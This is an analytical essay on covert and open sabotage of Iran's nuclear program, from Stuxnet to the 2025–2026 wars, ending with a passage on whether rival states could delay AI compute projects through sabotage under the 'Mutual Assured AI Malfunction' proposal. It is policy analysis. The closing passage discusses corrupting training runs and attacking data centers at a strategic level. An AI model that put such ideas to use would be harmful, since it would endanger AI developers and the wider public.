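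The political scientist Austin Carson offers a more general explanation in *Secret Wars* (2018). He argues that states often hide their interventions to keep a conflict from escalating, and that rivals who find out may help them by staying quiet. During the Korean War, Washington knew that Soviet pilots were secretly flying against American ones, but kept this from the public, which might have demanded a wider war. On this view, an admission matters even when it reveals nothing new, because it changes what the other side's leaders have to do. Iran could decide for itself how seriously to take an attack by unnamed enemies. If Obama had announced that he had broken Iran's centrifuges, Iranian leaders would have looked weak doing nothing.

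Iran's conduct in 2010 fits this only in part. It played down the damage and would not name the worm, which made it easier to avoid a confrontation. But Salehi openly blamed Westerners, and a government embarrassed by its losses would have played them down anyway. Iran's silence also did not prevent it from later retaliating with cyberattacks, though it may have helped keep the retaliation deniable.

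The intelligence scholars Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich put more weight on what a sponsor gains when people see through its denial. In *Grey is the new black* (2018), they argue that plausible deniability was often a fiction even during the Cold War, and that leaders have learned to use implausible deniability instead. Everyone can guess who the sponsor is and infer how far its reach extends, while the sponsor avoids answering for the operation. In May 2011, for example, Gary Samore, the White House coordinator for arms control, said on American television that he was glad the Iranians were having trouble with their centrifuges, and that the United States and its allies were doing everything they could to complicate matters. *The Daily Telegraph* reported that a video shown at the retirement party of Israel's military chief, Gabi Ashkenazi, included Stuxnet among his successes.

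These two benefits conflict, because Carson's depends on the target being able to ignore what the sponsor did, while a sponsor that wants to impress people needs them to notice it. A few hints probably do little harm, but each one makes it harder for the target's leaders to pretend they do not know.

The US government did not acknowledge the operation even when it convicted someone over the leak. In *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, announced that Cartwright had disclosed top secret information, but it did not mention Iran, Israel or Stuxnet. CFJC Today's *Former general pleads guilty in false statements probe* (2016), a news report from the same day, named both Iran and Stuxnet. By announcing that classified information had appeared in a reporter's articles and book, prosecutors in effect confirmed that some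 of what he wrote was true, but not which parts.

### What a second sponsor adds

Because the operation was joint, the United States could not admit its role without also exposing Israel, and that seems to have affected the Cartwright case. According to The Washington Post's *Leak investigation stalls amid fears of confirming U.S.-Israel operation* (2015), officials feared that a trial would force the government to confirm the joint operation. They could have gone ahead with a prosecution against Israel's wishes, but relations were already bad because the two governments disagreed about the nuclear talks with Iran. The officials also worried about the effect on the talks.

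Prosecutors had asked the White House counsel, Kathryn Ruemmler, to declassify the material they needed, and she refused. The defense could have made the prosecution harder still by demanding more secrets in court, a tactic lawyers call graymail. For example, Cartwright's lawyer might have asked for documents showing that other officials could have been the source.

Another case suggests that Israel's involvement helps explain why the government held back. The Washington Post notes that, to convict a CIA officer of leaking, the government disclosed sensitive details of another plan to sabotage Iran's nuclear program and even let a Russian scientist who had taken part testify. That plan was more than a decade old and seems to have had no foreign partner. Its age may explain some of the government's openness, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But prosecutors charged Cartwright more than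 a year after the 2015 nuclear deal, when the talks were no longer a reason to hold back, and they still chose a charge of lying to the FBI, which did not require them to prove in court what the operation had been.

Having a partner makes an official admission less likely, because each government has to consider how the admission would affect the other. It also makes a leak more likely, because more people know the secret. If each government had an independent 10% chance of leaking in a given year, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of them leaked. In the case of Olympic Games, people in both countries talked to reporters, and neither government has confirmed what they said.

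### How hidden sabotage could help sanctions

Besides protecting the sponsor, secrecy may help sabotage persuade a target to give up its program. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, argue that sabotage can have this effect, but mainly while the target does not suspect it. Threats normally work only if the target knows what is hurting it and how to make it stop, but hidden sabotage can lead a government to believe that its own engineers are not good enough. Sanctions make the program more expensive, hidden sabotage makes it look less likely to succeed, and the two together may persuade a government that would have resisted either one alone.

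In their formal model, an attacker can threaten sanctions and can also secretly sabotage a program. The program's true chance of success is b, which the target cannot observe directly. It sees only a signal θ, which one can think of as the results coming out of the plant:

- without sabotage, θ = b
- with sabotage, θ = b/(1 + γ)

where γ measures how badly the sabotage distorts the results. The target does not know whether its opponent is capable of this. It gives a probability p to facing one that finds sabotage too costly to attempt, and 1 − p to facing one that will go ahead. The sabotage in the model does no physical damage, because the authors want to isolate its effect on what the target believes.

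Success is worth V to the target, and carrying on means paying S in sanctions. It therefore continues only if it puts its chance of success above S/V. Since it knows that somebody may have distorted its results, it corrects them upward:

estimated chance = [p + (1 − p)(1 + γ)] × θ

Suppose the sanctions would do harm equal to 30% of the program's value, and that sabotage makes the chance of success look half as large as it is, so γ = 1. If sabotage were impossible, the target would give up whenever its chance of success was below 30%. The table shows what happens when sabotage is possible.

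| Chance the target gives to facing a capable saboteur | Gives up a sabotaged program if its true chance is below | Gives up an untouched program if its true chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% |
| Close to 100% | 30% | 15% |

*Calculated from the formulas of Vićić and colleagues, with invented values.*

Sabotage is very effective against an unsuspecting target. A program with a 55% chance of success appears to have less than a 28% chance, and the target abandons it. The advantage shrinks as the target grows more suspicious, and a target that is certain of sabotage corrects for the distortion completely. The attacker is then back at 30%, the same as if this kind of sabotage didn't exist, but it still has to pay for the operation.

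The attacker cannot simply stop, however. A target that is sure of sabotage doubles every result it sees, so if the attacker quietly left the program alone, the target would double accurate results and give up only if its true chance of success was below 15%. Suppose the attacker values stopping the program at 100 and loses 1 by imposing sanctions, and all true chances of success are equally likely. Leaving the program alone would then mean a loss of about 3.5. If an attack means a loss of 2, the attacker will keep attacking, even though it would be 2 better off if it had never had the ability and everyone knew that. If it publicly renounced sabotage, the target would have little reason to believe it.

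The last column also matters for states that cannot carry out such sabotage. If the target wrongly thinks they can, it will dismiss genuine failures as sabotage and be harder to persuade. A state that boasts about cyber powers it lacks may therefore weaken its own sanctions.

The model probably somewhat overstates how useful hidden sabotage would be, because it keeps the chance of sabotage fixed at 1 − p for any result that sabotage could have produced. Poor results are more common when somebody is sabotaging the program, so a poor result should make the target more suspicious. If all true chances of success are equally likely beforehand, correcting for this lowers the table's 50% to 45% and its 40% to 36%. The benefit then fades sooner, though the general conclusion still holds.

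### What one failure tells the target

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why suspicion protects a target from discouragement. Suppose a government gives its project a 50% chance of being workable. A test fails with probability 0.3 if the project is workable and 0.8 if it is not. After one failure, the chance that it is workable is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15/0.55 ≈ 27%

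Now suppose the government thinks there is an 80% chance that saboteurs made the test fail regardless of the design. A failure was then likely either way. Its probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 if the project is workable and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 if it is not, so the updated chance is

(0.5 × 0.86) / (0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.96) = 0.43/0.91 ≈ 47%

A government that would give up if its estimate fell below 30% abandons the project in the first case and barely changes its estimate in the second. The gap widens as failures accumulate. After five in a row, the unsuspecting government thinks there is less than a 1% chance that the project is workable. If the suspicious government gives each failure the same 80% chance of being sabotage, it still thinks the chance is about 37%.

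A successful test, however, raises the chance to 78% in both cases. Sabotage in the model always causes a failure, so a test that succeeds cannot have been sabotaged. A government that expects sabotage therefore gives less weight to its failures but full weight to its successes. If nobody is sabotaging it, it will tend to become overconfident, which is why the attacker in the model has to keep sabotaging.

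### Whether Iran lost confidence

There is some evidence that Stuxnet had this effect on Iran. Sanger's sources claimed that the failures made the Iranians feel stupid, as intended, and that Iran fired people. Vićić and colleagues suggest that Iran's doubts about its engineers also helped lead it to negotiate. They argue that Iran showed little interest in limiting its program before 2007, but later held secret talks with the Obama administration and signed the 2015 deal. They admit that nobody can know what would have happened without the worm.

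This part of their case is not very convincing. Iran had negotiated before, and in 2003 it suspended enrichment. Its leaders could also see enriched uranium production rising while the centrifuges broke, which should have reassured them. And most of the serious bargaining came after 2010, when Iran knew about the sabotage and, according to the model, should have become more stubborn. They reply that by then the talks had their own momentum. That may be right, but tougher sanctions could explain the timing even if Iran's leaders had not lost confidence.

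Iran was also probably never as unsuspecting as the model's ideal target. Zetter told Rhysider that when centrifuges at the pilot plant spun out of control in 2006, Iranian engineers eventually traced the problem to sabotaged power supplies from Turkey. So they knew before Stuxnet arrived that somebody was tampering with their equipment. When centrifuges later failed, they searched the neighboring machines for signs of sabotage. They seem to have expected sabotaged parts but not malicious code. The firings are ambiguous too, since a government might dismiss engineers because it thinks they are incompetent or spies.

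### Whether known sabotage still slows a program

That ambiguity points to an effect that the model leaves out. A government that knows about sabotage may still believe in the project but lose time because it no longer trusts its suppliers, instruments or staff. Sanger reports that the Iranians distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. If a program spends one working day in ten on such checks, each year's work takes about 40 days longer. The attacker pays nothing for this delay, which can continue after the attacks have stopped.

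Vićić and colleagues recognize that suspicion of traitors can damage an organization, but they count this mainly as a benefit of hidden sabotage. The damage could easily be greater once the sabotage is known, because those hunting for traitors then know that a crime took place. North Korea may be an example. After a series of missile failures, Kim Jong-un reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was sabotaging the tests, and had his officials search for spies. It is uncertain whether there was any American sabotage. But Kim seems to have treated sabotage as a reason to look for spies rather than to doubt his engineers. He built apartment towers for his missile scientists and held galas in their honor, and the program went on to succeed.

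Suspicion did not cripple Iran's program either. Production held steady in the months after researchers exposed the worm. Known sabotage can probably still delay a determined government by weeks or months, but it is less likely to make that government give up, because officials can blame every failure on sabotage.

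## Later sabotage, Iranian retaliation and the move to open war

Sabotage of Iran's nuclear program continued after researchers exposed Stuxnet in 2010, but most of it no longer relied on malware. Attackers planted explosives, killed scientists and twice wrecked parts of Natanz. The evidence usually points to Israel, but how often the United States helped is much less clear. Iran attacked foreign companies' computers, enriched uranium to higher levels and limited inspections. In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and in February 2026 they began a longer war.

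### Tampered parts and dead scientists

Iranian officials have reported several cases of sabotage since 2010. In September 2012 Fereydoon Abbasi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told the IAEA that explosives had cut the power lines to Fordo, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. The same month a senior member of parliament accused Siemens of selling Iran equipment with small explosives inside, which the company denied. In January 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, then a vice president, said that technicians had found explosives in a centrifuge platform bought by the atomic energy organization.

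These officials offered little evidence that outsiders could check, and they had a reason to blame saboteurs for ordinary failures. The CIA had slipped faulty parts into Iran's supply chain before, so the United States is a plausible suspect along with Israel, but no public evidence connects it to these cases. There is no good estimate of the delay. When technicians found the explosives in time, Iran lost only the hours spent searching, though it then had to search everything else it bought abroad.

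Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four Iranian scientists and engineers, two of them with magnetic bombs that motorcyclists stuck to their cars. Abbasi survived a similar attack in November 2010 and took charge of the atomic energy organization less than three months later. Israel has never claimed the killings. In February 2012 NBC News quoted American officials who said that Israel had trained and armed members of the People's Mujahedin, the exile movement behind the council that revealed Natanz in 2002, to carry them out. The movement denied this. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, categorically denied any American involvement in violence inside Iran. Her denial is fairly believable, because American officials were willing to implicate Israel and an executive order bans assassination.

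The killings did not visibly slow the program. Iran had installed about 8,000 centrifuges at Natanz by October 2011, and about 19,000 at Natanz and Fordo combined two years later. Iran also seems to have retaliated with similar attacks. In February 2012 a motorcyclist in New Delhi stuck a bomb to an Israeli embassy car and wounded a diplomat's wife. Israel blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

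The best-known victim was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former leader of the Amad Project, who died in an ambush outside Tehran in November 2020. *The New York Times* reported the next year that the Mossad had killed him with a remote-controlled machine gun operated from another country. It also reported that preparations began after the head of the Mossad met President Trump and other senior American officials. Washington may therefore have known of the plan and approved it, but nothing suggests that Americans took part.

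Fakhrizadeh did not run the centrifuge plants, so his death probably did little to delay enrichment, though Iran would have missed his experience if it had decided to build a bomb. His death had a much larger political effect. Within a week, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20% and to cut back inspections unless sanctions eased. The stated reason for the law was American sanctions, but Fakhrizadeh's death helped its supporters pass it. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and stopped allowing some inspections in February.

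### The assembly hall at Natanz

In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, according to Zetter's Zero Day article *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. A Middle Eastern intelligence official told *The New York Times* that Israel had planted a bomb. Some officials also told the newspaper that the United States and Israel had a joint strategy of attacks short of war, but that is far from proof that Americans were involved at Natanz.

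Intelligence officials thought Iran might need up to two years to restore its capacity to make advanced centrifuges, while independent analysts estimated a setback of a year or more. The centrifuges already running in the underground halls kept enriching uranium, so the attack slowed the plant's growth but did not reduce its current output.

Two months later Iran announced that it would build a replacement hall inside a mountain near Natanz. Zero Day also mentions cyberattacks on Israel's water supply after the explosion. But Israel had already blamed Iran for a similar attack that April, so the explosion cannot have been the only motive for them.

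### A blackout during nuclear talks

The attack of April 11, 2021 came at a much more delicate time. Trump had withdrawn the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, and the Biden administration wanted to revive it. Indirect talks had opened in Vienna days before the attack. Iran had just started up a small group of IR-6 centrifuges, probably to strengthen its bargaining position. These were far more efficient than the IR-1 and forbidden under the agreement.

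Early Israeli reports called the attack a cyberattack, but an intelligence source soon told *The New York Times* that someone had smuggled a bomb into Natanz and detonated it remotely. Iran also ruled out a cyberattack. It named a suspect, Reza Karimi, and one Iranian official said that 300 pounds of explosives had arrived inside equipment that Iran had sent abroad for repair.

The bomb destroyed the main power distribution system and the emergency backup. Albright thinks the real target was the centrifuges, because engineers can soon restore ordinary power. If the power simply stops, an IR-1 cannot slow down in stages, with pauses for the rotor to settle, and the rotor can scrape against its casing and fly apart. To cause this, the attackers had to destroy the backup as well, since it would have kept the machines spinning. Abbasi, by then a member of parliament, called the plan "very beautiful".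 (Israel killed him in the strikes of June 2025.)

So the attackers exploited much the same weakness in the IR-1's rotor as Stuxnet had, but did not try to pass the damage off as bad engineering. Israel could at most hide its role, and it hardly tried to. American and Israeli sources told reporters that the Mossad was responsible, and on the same day Israel's military chief, Aviv Kohavi, spoke publicly of enemies who were "seeing our capabilities". Iran's foreign minister, Zarif, blamed Israel and called the attack "nuclear terrorism".

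The White House said that the United States was "not involved in any manner". The denial is credible because the attack threatened talks that Washington wanted to succeed, and the American defense secretary was visiting Israel that day. *The New York Times* later reported that Israel had given less than two hours' notice, too little for the Americans to assess the plan or object. Albright read the timing as a message that Israel would not accept a return to the old agreement. The Olympic Games partnership had given Washington some influence over Israel's actions, but in 2021 Israel apparently acted alone, partly to influence American policy.

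News reports put the setback at nine months. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, told Zero Day that replacing a transformer would take only a few weeks. Repairing the cascades would take longer, because metal dust from broken rotors gets into the narrow pipes and can wreck other machines. But he thought Iran could leave the damaged cascades alone and install about 1,500 IR-2m centrifuges in an empty part of the hall. Each does about four times the work of an IR-1, so they would restore the lost capacity in roughly six months.

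Iran recovered at about that pace. By November 13 it was feeding uranium into 28 cascades of IR-1s, six of IR-2ms and two of a newer model, and inspection data suggested that Natanz had almost fully recovered.

The loss of output was smaller than either figure suggests. Natanz had about 6,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms before the attack, which together did the work of 10,000 IR-1s. Suppose that the blackout stopped every IR-1, that the IR-2ms kept running, as Iranian officials implied, and that Iran brought capacity back steadily over seven months. It would have been missing 60% of its capacity at first and 30% on average, so

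delay = 7 months × 0.3 ≈ 2 months of production

If the IR-2ms had also stopped, the figure would be three and a half months. So the nine-month estimate is reasonable only as a guess at how long full repairs would take.

### What 60% enrichment changed

Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, higher than it had ever gone. That would leave very little work before the uranium was usable in a bomb. For one bomb's worth of 90% uranium, a plant with 6,000 IR-1s would need roughly:

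| Starting material | Enrichment work left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4,700 SWU | 1 year |
| 3.5% | 1,800 SWU | 4½ months |
| 20% | 290 SWU | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 60 SWU | 5 days |

*Calculated for 25 kg of U-235, at 0.8 SWU per centrifuge a year. The waste contains 0.4% U-235 in the first two rows, 3.5% in the third and 20% in the fourth. Setting up the cascades would take extra time.*

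A saboteur also has to destroy far more of the plant to make a difference once Iran has a stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Iran would need about 27,000 IR-1s to produce enough material for a bomb in a month if it started with enough 3.5% uranium, but fewer than 1,000 if it started with enough 60% uranium. Breaking several thousand centrifuges would delay a first bomb considerably if Iran had only the 3.5% uranium, and perhaps not at all if it had the 60%.

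Iran did not have that stock in April 2021 and took until about mid-2022 to build up enough for one bomb. The sabotage was also only part of the reason for the decision to enrich to 60%. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had said in February 2021, two months before the explosion, that Iran might go to 60% if it needed to. Higher enrichment also gave Iran more to trade away in Vienna. The attack probably determined when Iran took the step and made it easier to defend at home, but Iran might well have taken it anyway.

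Iran also restricted inspectors' access to Natanz, citing security. In June 2021 another attack, which Iran again blamed on Israel, hit a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj and destroyed one of the IAEA's cameras. Iran did not let the agency replace its cameras there until December. The attack damaged Iran's equipment, but it also led to months in which nobody outside the country could be sure how many centrifuge parts Iran was making.

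European Union officials warned that the attack endangered the Vienna talks. The talks continued after the explosion but stalled the following year. The attack seems unlikely to have been the decisive reason, since the United States and Iran also disagreed about sanctions and about what would happen if a later US president withdrew again.

### Banks, an oil company and a casino

Most of the cyberattacks that American officials describe as Iranian retaliation came earlier, between late 2011 and 2014. The evidence is strongest for the attacks on American banks. Over about a year and a half, hackers flooded the websites of 46 financial companies with traffic, locking out customers and costing the companies tens of millions of dollars. In March 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians over the attacks. They worked for two companies it linked to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most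 powerful military force. Indictments that name individuals usually rest on detailed evidence, but no court has tested the evidence in this case because the men never stood trial.

In August 2012 a wiper, a program that erases data, disabled about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, but oil production continued. A previously unknown group claimed responsibility and cited Saudi policy in the region. American officials blamed Iran, which denied involvement. The US government seems to have been confident in private that Iran was responsible, but it never published a case as detailed as the one about the banks.

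Hackers also wiped computers at the Las Vegas Sands casino company in February 2014. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate a year later that Iran was responsible, but did not explain how he knew. The likely motive was a remark by the company's owner, Sheldon Adelson, who had suggested four months before the attack that a nuclear weapon be exploded in the Iranian desert as a warning. The attack should therefore not be counted as a consequence of Stuxnet.

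The best evidence about Iran's motives is an NSA briefing from April 2013, leaked by Edward Snowden and published by The Intercept in 2015. According to the briefing, intercepted communications indicated that the attacks on banks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear program, and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. The briefing also attributed the Aramco attack to Iran and noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack four months earlier. The NSA concluded that Iran had shown it could learn from others' actions, and expected the attacks to continue. The briefing is more credible than an official's speech because the NSA wrote it for a meeting with its British counterpart, not for the public. But the US was itself one of the likely attackers of Iran, and the NSA could have misjudged how Iran saw things.

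Iran seems to have learned fairly simple techniques. None of these attacks reused Stuxnet's code or physically broke machinery, and erasing office computers takes far less knowledge than controlling a centrifuge cascade. The closest to Stuxnet was a minor intrusion in 2013, when one of the seven men charged over the bank attacks allegedly got into the control system of a small dam in New York State. He could not have opened the dam's gate, because workers had disconnected it for maintenance. The sabotage gave Iran a grievance, and the attack on its oil industry may have given it a model to copy, but Iran did not gain a weapon as capable as Stuxnet.

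Obama had worried that even a limited American admission would let others justify attacks of their own. Iran attacked without any such admission, so keeping the operation covert did not prevent retaliation. Secrecy may have helped limit the retaliation, since Iran also concealed its role by attributing its attacks to invented groups, and neither side had to treat the exchange as an act of war.

### Nitro Zeus and the 2015 agreement

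The United States prepared a much larger cyberattack in case diplomacy failed and it had to fight Iran. Sanger and Mark Mazzetti described the plan, called Nitro Zeus, in *The New York Times* in February 2016, using research for the documentary *Zero Days* and their own interviews. The attack would have disabled Iran's air defenses, its communications and important parts of its power grid. Thousands of people worked on the plan at one time or another, and they placed hidden code in Iranian networks so the attack would be ready if a president ordered it. Intelligence agencies also planned a narrower covert attack on the computers at Fordo.

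Unlike Stuxnet, Nitro Zeus was meant to help win a war quickly, perhaps with less bombing, and it would have been impossible to pass off as a series of faults. Preparing it was also risky, because if Iranian engineers had found American code in the power grid, they could not have told whether it was there for an emergency or for an imminent attack.

The government shelved the plan after Iran and six major powers reached a nuclear agreement in July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. It also cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, and could use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

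That estimate holds up. The permitted stockpile contained about 200 kg of enriched uranium, a quarter of the 800 kg needed for one bomb, so Iran would have to start from natural uranium for the rest. The whole process would take about 4,000 SWU, or about a year's work for the permitted IR-1s, which could do about 4,050 SWU a year. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, and Iran continued to do so for about a year after Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018.

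### Whether the time was useful

At best, the covert campaign kept the conflict from becoming a war until diplomats could reach this agreement. The months of enrichment that Iran lost to Stuxnet cannot alone explain that outcome, because researchers exposed the worm five years before the agreement, and Iran had more than twice as many centrifuges in 2013, when it accepted an interim deal, as in 2011. If the sabotage helped, it did so mainly by discouraging Israel from bombing Iran in the meantime.

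There is some evidence that the sabotage helped prevent an Israeli attack. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Ehud Barak, the former defense minister, said that he and Netanyahu had wanted to attack Iran in 2010, 2011 and 2012. In 2010 the military chief would not confirm that the army was ready. In 2011 two ministers changed their minds, and in 2012 the date clashed with a joint exercise with the Americans. One of the two ministers, Moshe Yaalon, had said publicly in December 2010 that Iran's technical difficulties gave the West up to three more years. Yaalon may have had several reasons to hold back, but believing there was more time would have given him less reason to support an immediate attack. If his support would have tipped the decision, the sabotage may have helped prevent a war by persuading him to wait.

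American pressure, doubts among Israel's own generals and sanctions probably mattered more than the covert campaign. Sanctions gave Israel another reason to wait and Iran a reason to negotiate. The covert campaign still deserves some credit for the years up to 2015, and whatever caused the delay, governments used it well by reaching an agreement.

The opposing view is that covert action made Iran more determined and better protected, and only delayed the war. Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Iran was already digging Fordo into a mountain before 2010, when it did not yet know about Stuxnet, and fear of air strikes is enough to explain that. Iran broke the agreement's enrichment limit in July 2019, a year before the explosion in the assembly hall, and the more obvious cause is the American withdrawal and renewed sanctions.

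The argument is much stronger for 2020 and 2021. Iran began enriching uranium to 20% after Fakhrizadeh's death. After the April 2021 explosion, it went to 60%, replaced some of the broken machines with better ones and let inspectors see less. Iran had other motives both times, but the sabotage gave hard-liners an occasion to escalate and weakened anyone who argued for patience. Iran lost about two to four months of output in 2021, but it soon held uranium that it could enrich to weapons grade within days.

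Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium became a large part of the case for war. Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined soon afterward. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating (Murphy 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). The two governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, while the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. Both statements could be true, because with that stock Iran could be close to a bomb without having decided to build one.

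The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, by then openly using cyber operations to support bombing. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, publicly credited cyber operations with disrupting Iran's communications and sensors. Israel had reportedly used hacked traffic cameras in Tehran to confirm that Khamenei was meeting senior officials, and its strike killed him. About four hours into the attack, Iran shut down the internet nationwide, which also cut off some of the attackers' access. Uren suggests that cyber operations may be most useful in the first hours of a war, because the more harm they do, the likelier the victim is to take drastic measures. Nitro Zeus would also have risked provoking such measures.

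The favorable and unfavorable views are compatible if they apply to different years. Before 2015 the sabotage was quiet, the two allies worked together, and a delay could help negotiations. In 2021 Israel acted without its partner, and its obvious sabotage harmed the negotiations. The earlier restraint was still worthwhile even though war eventually came, because fifteen years without a war is a considerable benefit. But by 2025 Israel and the United States faced a far more dangerous stockpile than Iran had in 2010.

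### Uranium that inspectors cannot reach

The IAEA reported on November 13, 2026 that Iran had still not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in June 2025. The agency therefore cannot verify Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which it should check every month under its guidelines. Rafael Grossi, its director general, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors visited the power reactor at Bushehr in September, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but the reactor runs on Russian fuel, so the visit is of little use for judging the enrichment program.

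Iran told the agency that it could not discuss new inspections while Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume them when conditions allowed. It complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the program, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. After years of sabotage and repeated bombing, Iran has some reason to fear that inspection data could help someone choose the next target, though a government that wanted to hide its uranium would make the same complaint. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the agency's board meeting the following week (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

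Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. They had planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. Reuters reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, but the IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

Most of the uranium is probably at Isfahan too. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265–287 kg may be buried there and up to 80 kg at Fordo, with the rest at Natanz. The Natanz share would then be at least 74 kg, more than enough for a bomb. The uranium is mostly in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without heavy equipment if it could get into the tunnels. American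 intelligence agencies reportedly think Iran can still reach the Isfahan uranium through a narrow opening, though the site is under constant surveillance.

Iran has lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, but it may be preparing to replace some of it. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) uses satellite images to show more construction in 2026 than in any earlier year at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground nuclear site near Natanz. The images cannot show whether Iran will use the site to assemble centrifuges, run them or store uranium. By the figures above, fewer than 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges, or about 230 IR-2ms, could enrich enough of the 60% uranium for a bomb within a month.

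In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that would have dealt with this uranium first. It required Iran at a minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Diluting the stock to 3.5% would raise the enrichment work needed for one bomb from about 60 SWU to 1,800. The fighting resumed in July, and the 60 days set aside to negotiate a final agreement ended on August 17 without one. In early December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was ready for either diplomacy or another war, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

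## Whether sabotage could delay an AI compute project

In March 2025, three months before the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicted that states would treat one another's most ambitious AI projects much as the United States and Israel had treated Natanz. The paper's concern was superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Building it would probably take a compute project, a concentrated effort to develop advanced AI using very large numbers of specialized chips. In a training run, these chips work in data centers for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of numbers (called weights) that determine how a model behaves. A saboteur could corrupt the computation, disrupt the facility or destroy the hardware.

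### What Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposes

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals would therefore disable the project before it got that far, and a government that expected this would not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it is already the default among AI powers.

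They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. espionage against the developer
2. covert sabotage, which quietly worsens a training run or makes hardware fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

The paper compares the second step with Stuxnet. Developers cannot reliably predict how a training run will turn out even when nothing is wrong, so a disappointing model could pass for bad luck, as a broken IR-1 centrifuge did. Fast16 is an even closer precedent, because it falsified calculations without breaking any machines.

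Sabotage that the victim mistakes for bad luck cannot deter, because the victim does not know that anyone has carried out a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, and a developer that knows about it will suspect sabotage whenever a run goes badly. That suspicion would make failures less discouraging, as it probably did for Iran. Covert sabotage under MAIM would therefore mostly delay projects, and deterrence would have to come mostly from the more visible steps.

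Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to leave their AI projects vulnerable, and suggest an understanding not to fortify data centers. It would resemble the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defenses, made because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. The paper also suggests inspections to help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

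Hendrycks and Khoja answered MAIM's main critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They emphasize that MAIM works by preemption, so a state only has to disrupt a threatening project in time, whereas nuclear deterrence requires it to be able to survive an attack, identify the attacker and hit back. They compare this preemption to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. Relying on preemption answers some objections, including the difficulty of attribution, but it makes MAIM depend heavily on how much delay sabotage can cause.

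### How a compute project differs from Natanz

| Feature | Natanz | Compute project | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | One main plant at first | Often several, sometimes in other countries | Defender |
| Equipment | Fragile, but with thousands of spares | Less fragile, but scarce and slow to replace in bulk | Saboteur, if the attack destroys chips |
| Saved work | Enriched uranium, which is hard to move | Copies of the model, which are easy to store elsewhere | Defender |
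| Outside suppliers | Many, often through smuggling | Very few makers of the best chips | Saboteur |
| Surviving knowledge | Engineers' experience | Engineers' experience, code and finished models | Defender |
| Visibility | Inspectors counted the centrifuges | Outsiders can see large buildings but not what the chips are doing | Mostly defender |

A developer with several sites can move its work between them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a developer could rebuild destroyed data centers or continue training elsewhere. Some of the other sites may be in neutral countries, and *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that a state trying to deny an enemy its computing might have to strike neutral territory. However, a company with dozens of data centers may have only one or two that can handle its largest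 training runs, and losing one of those would be much more serious than losing an average site.

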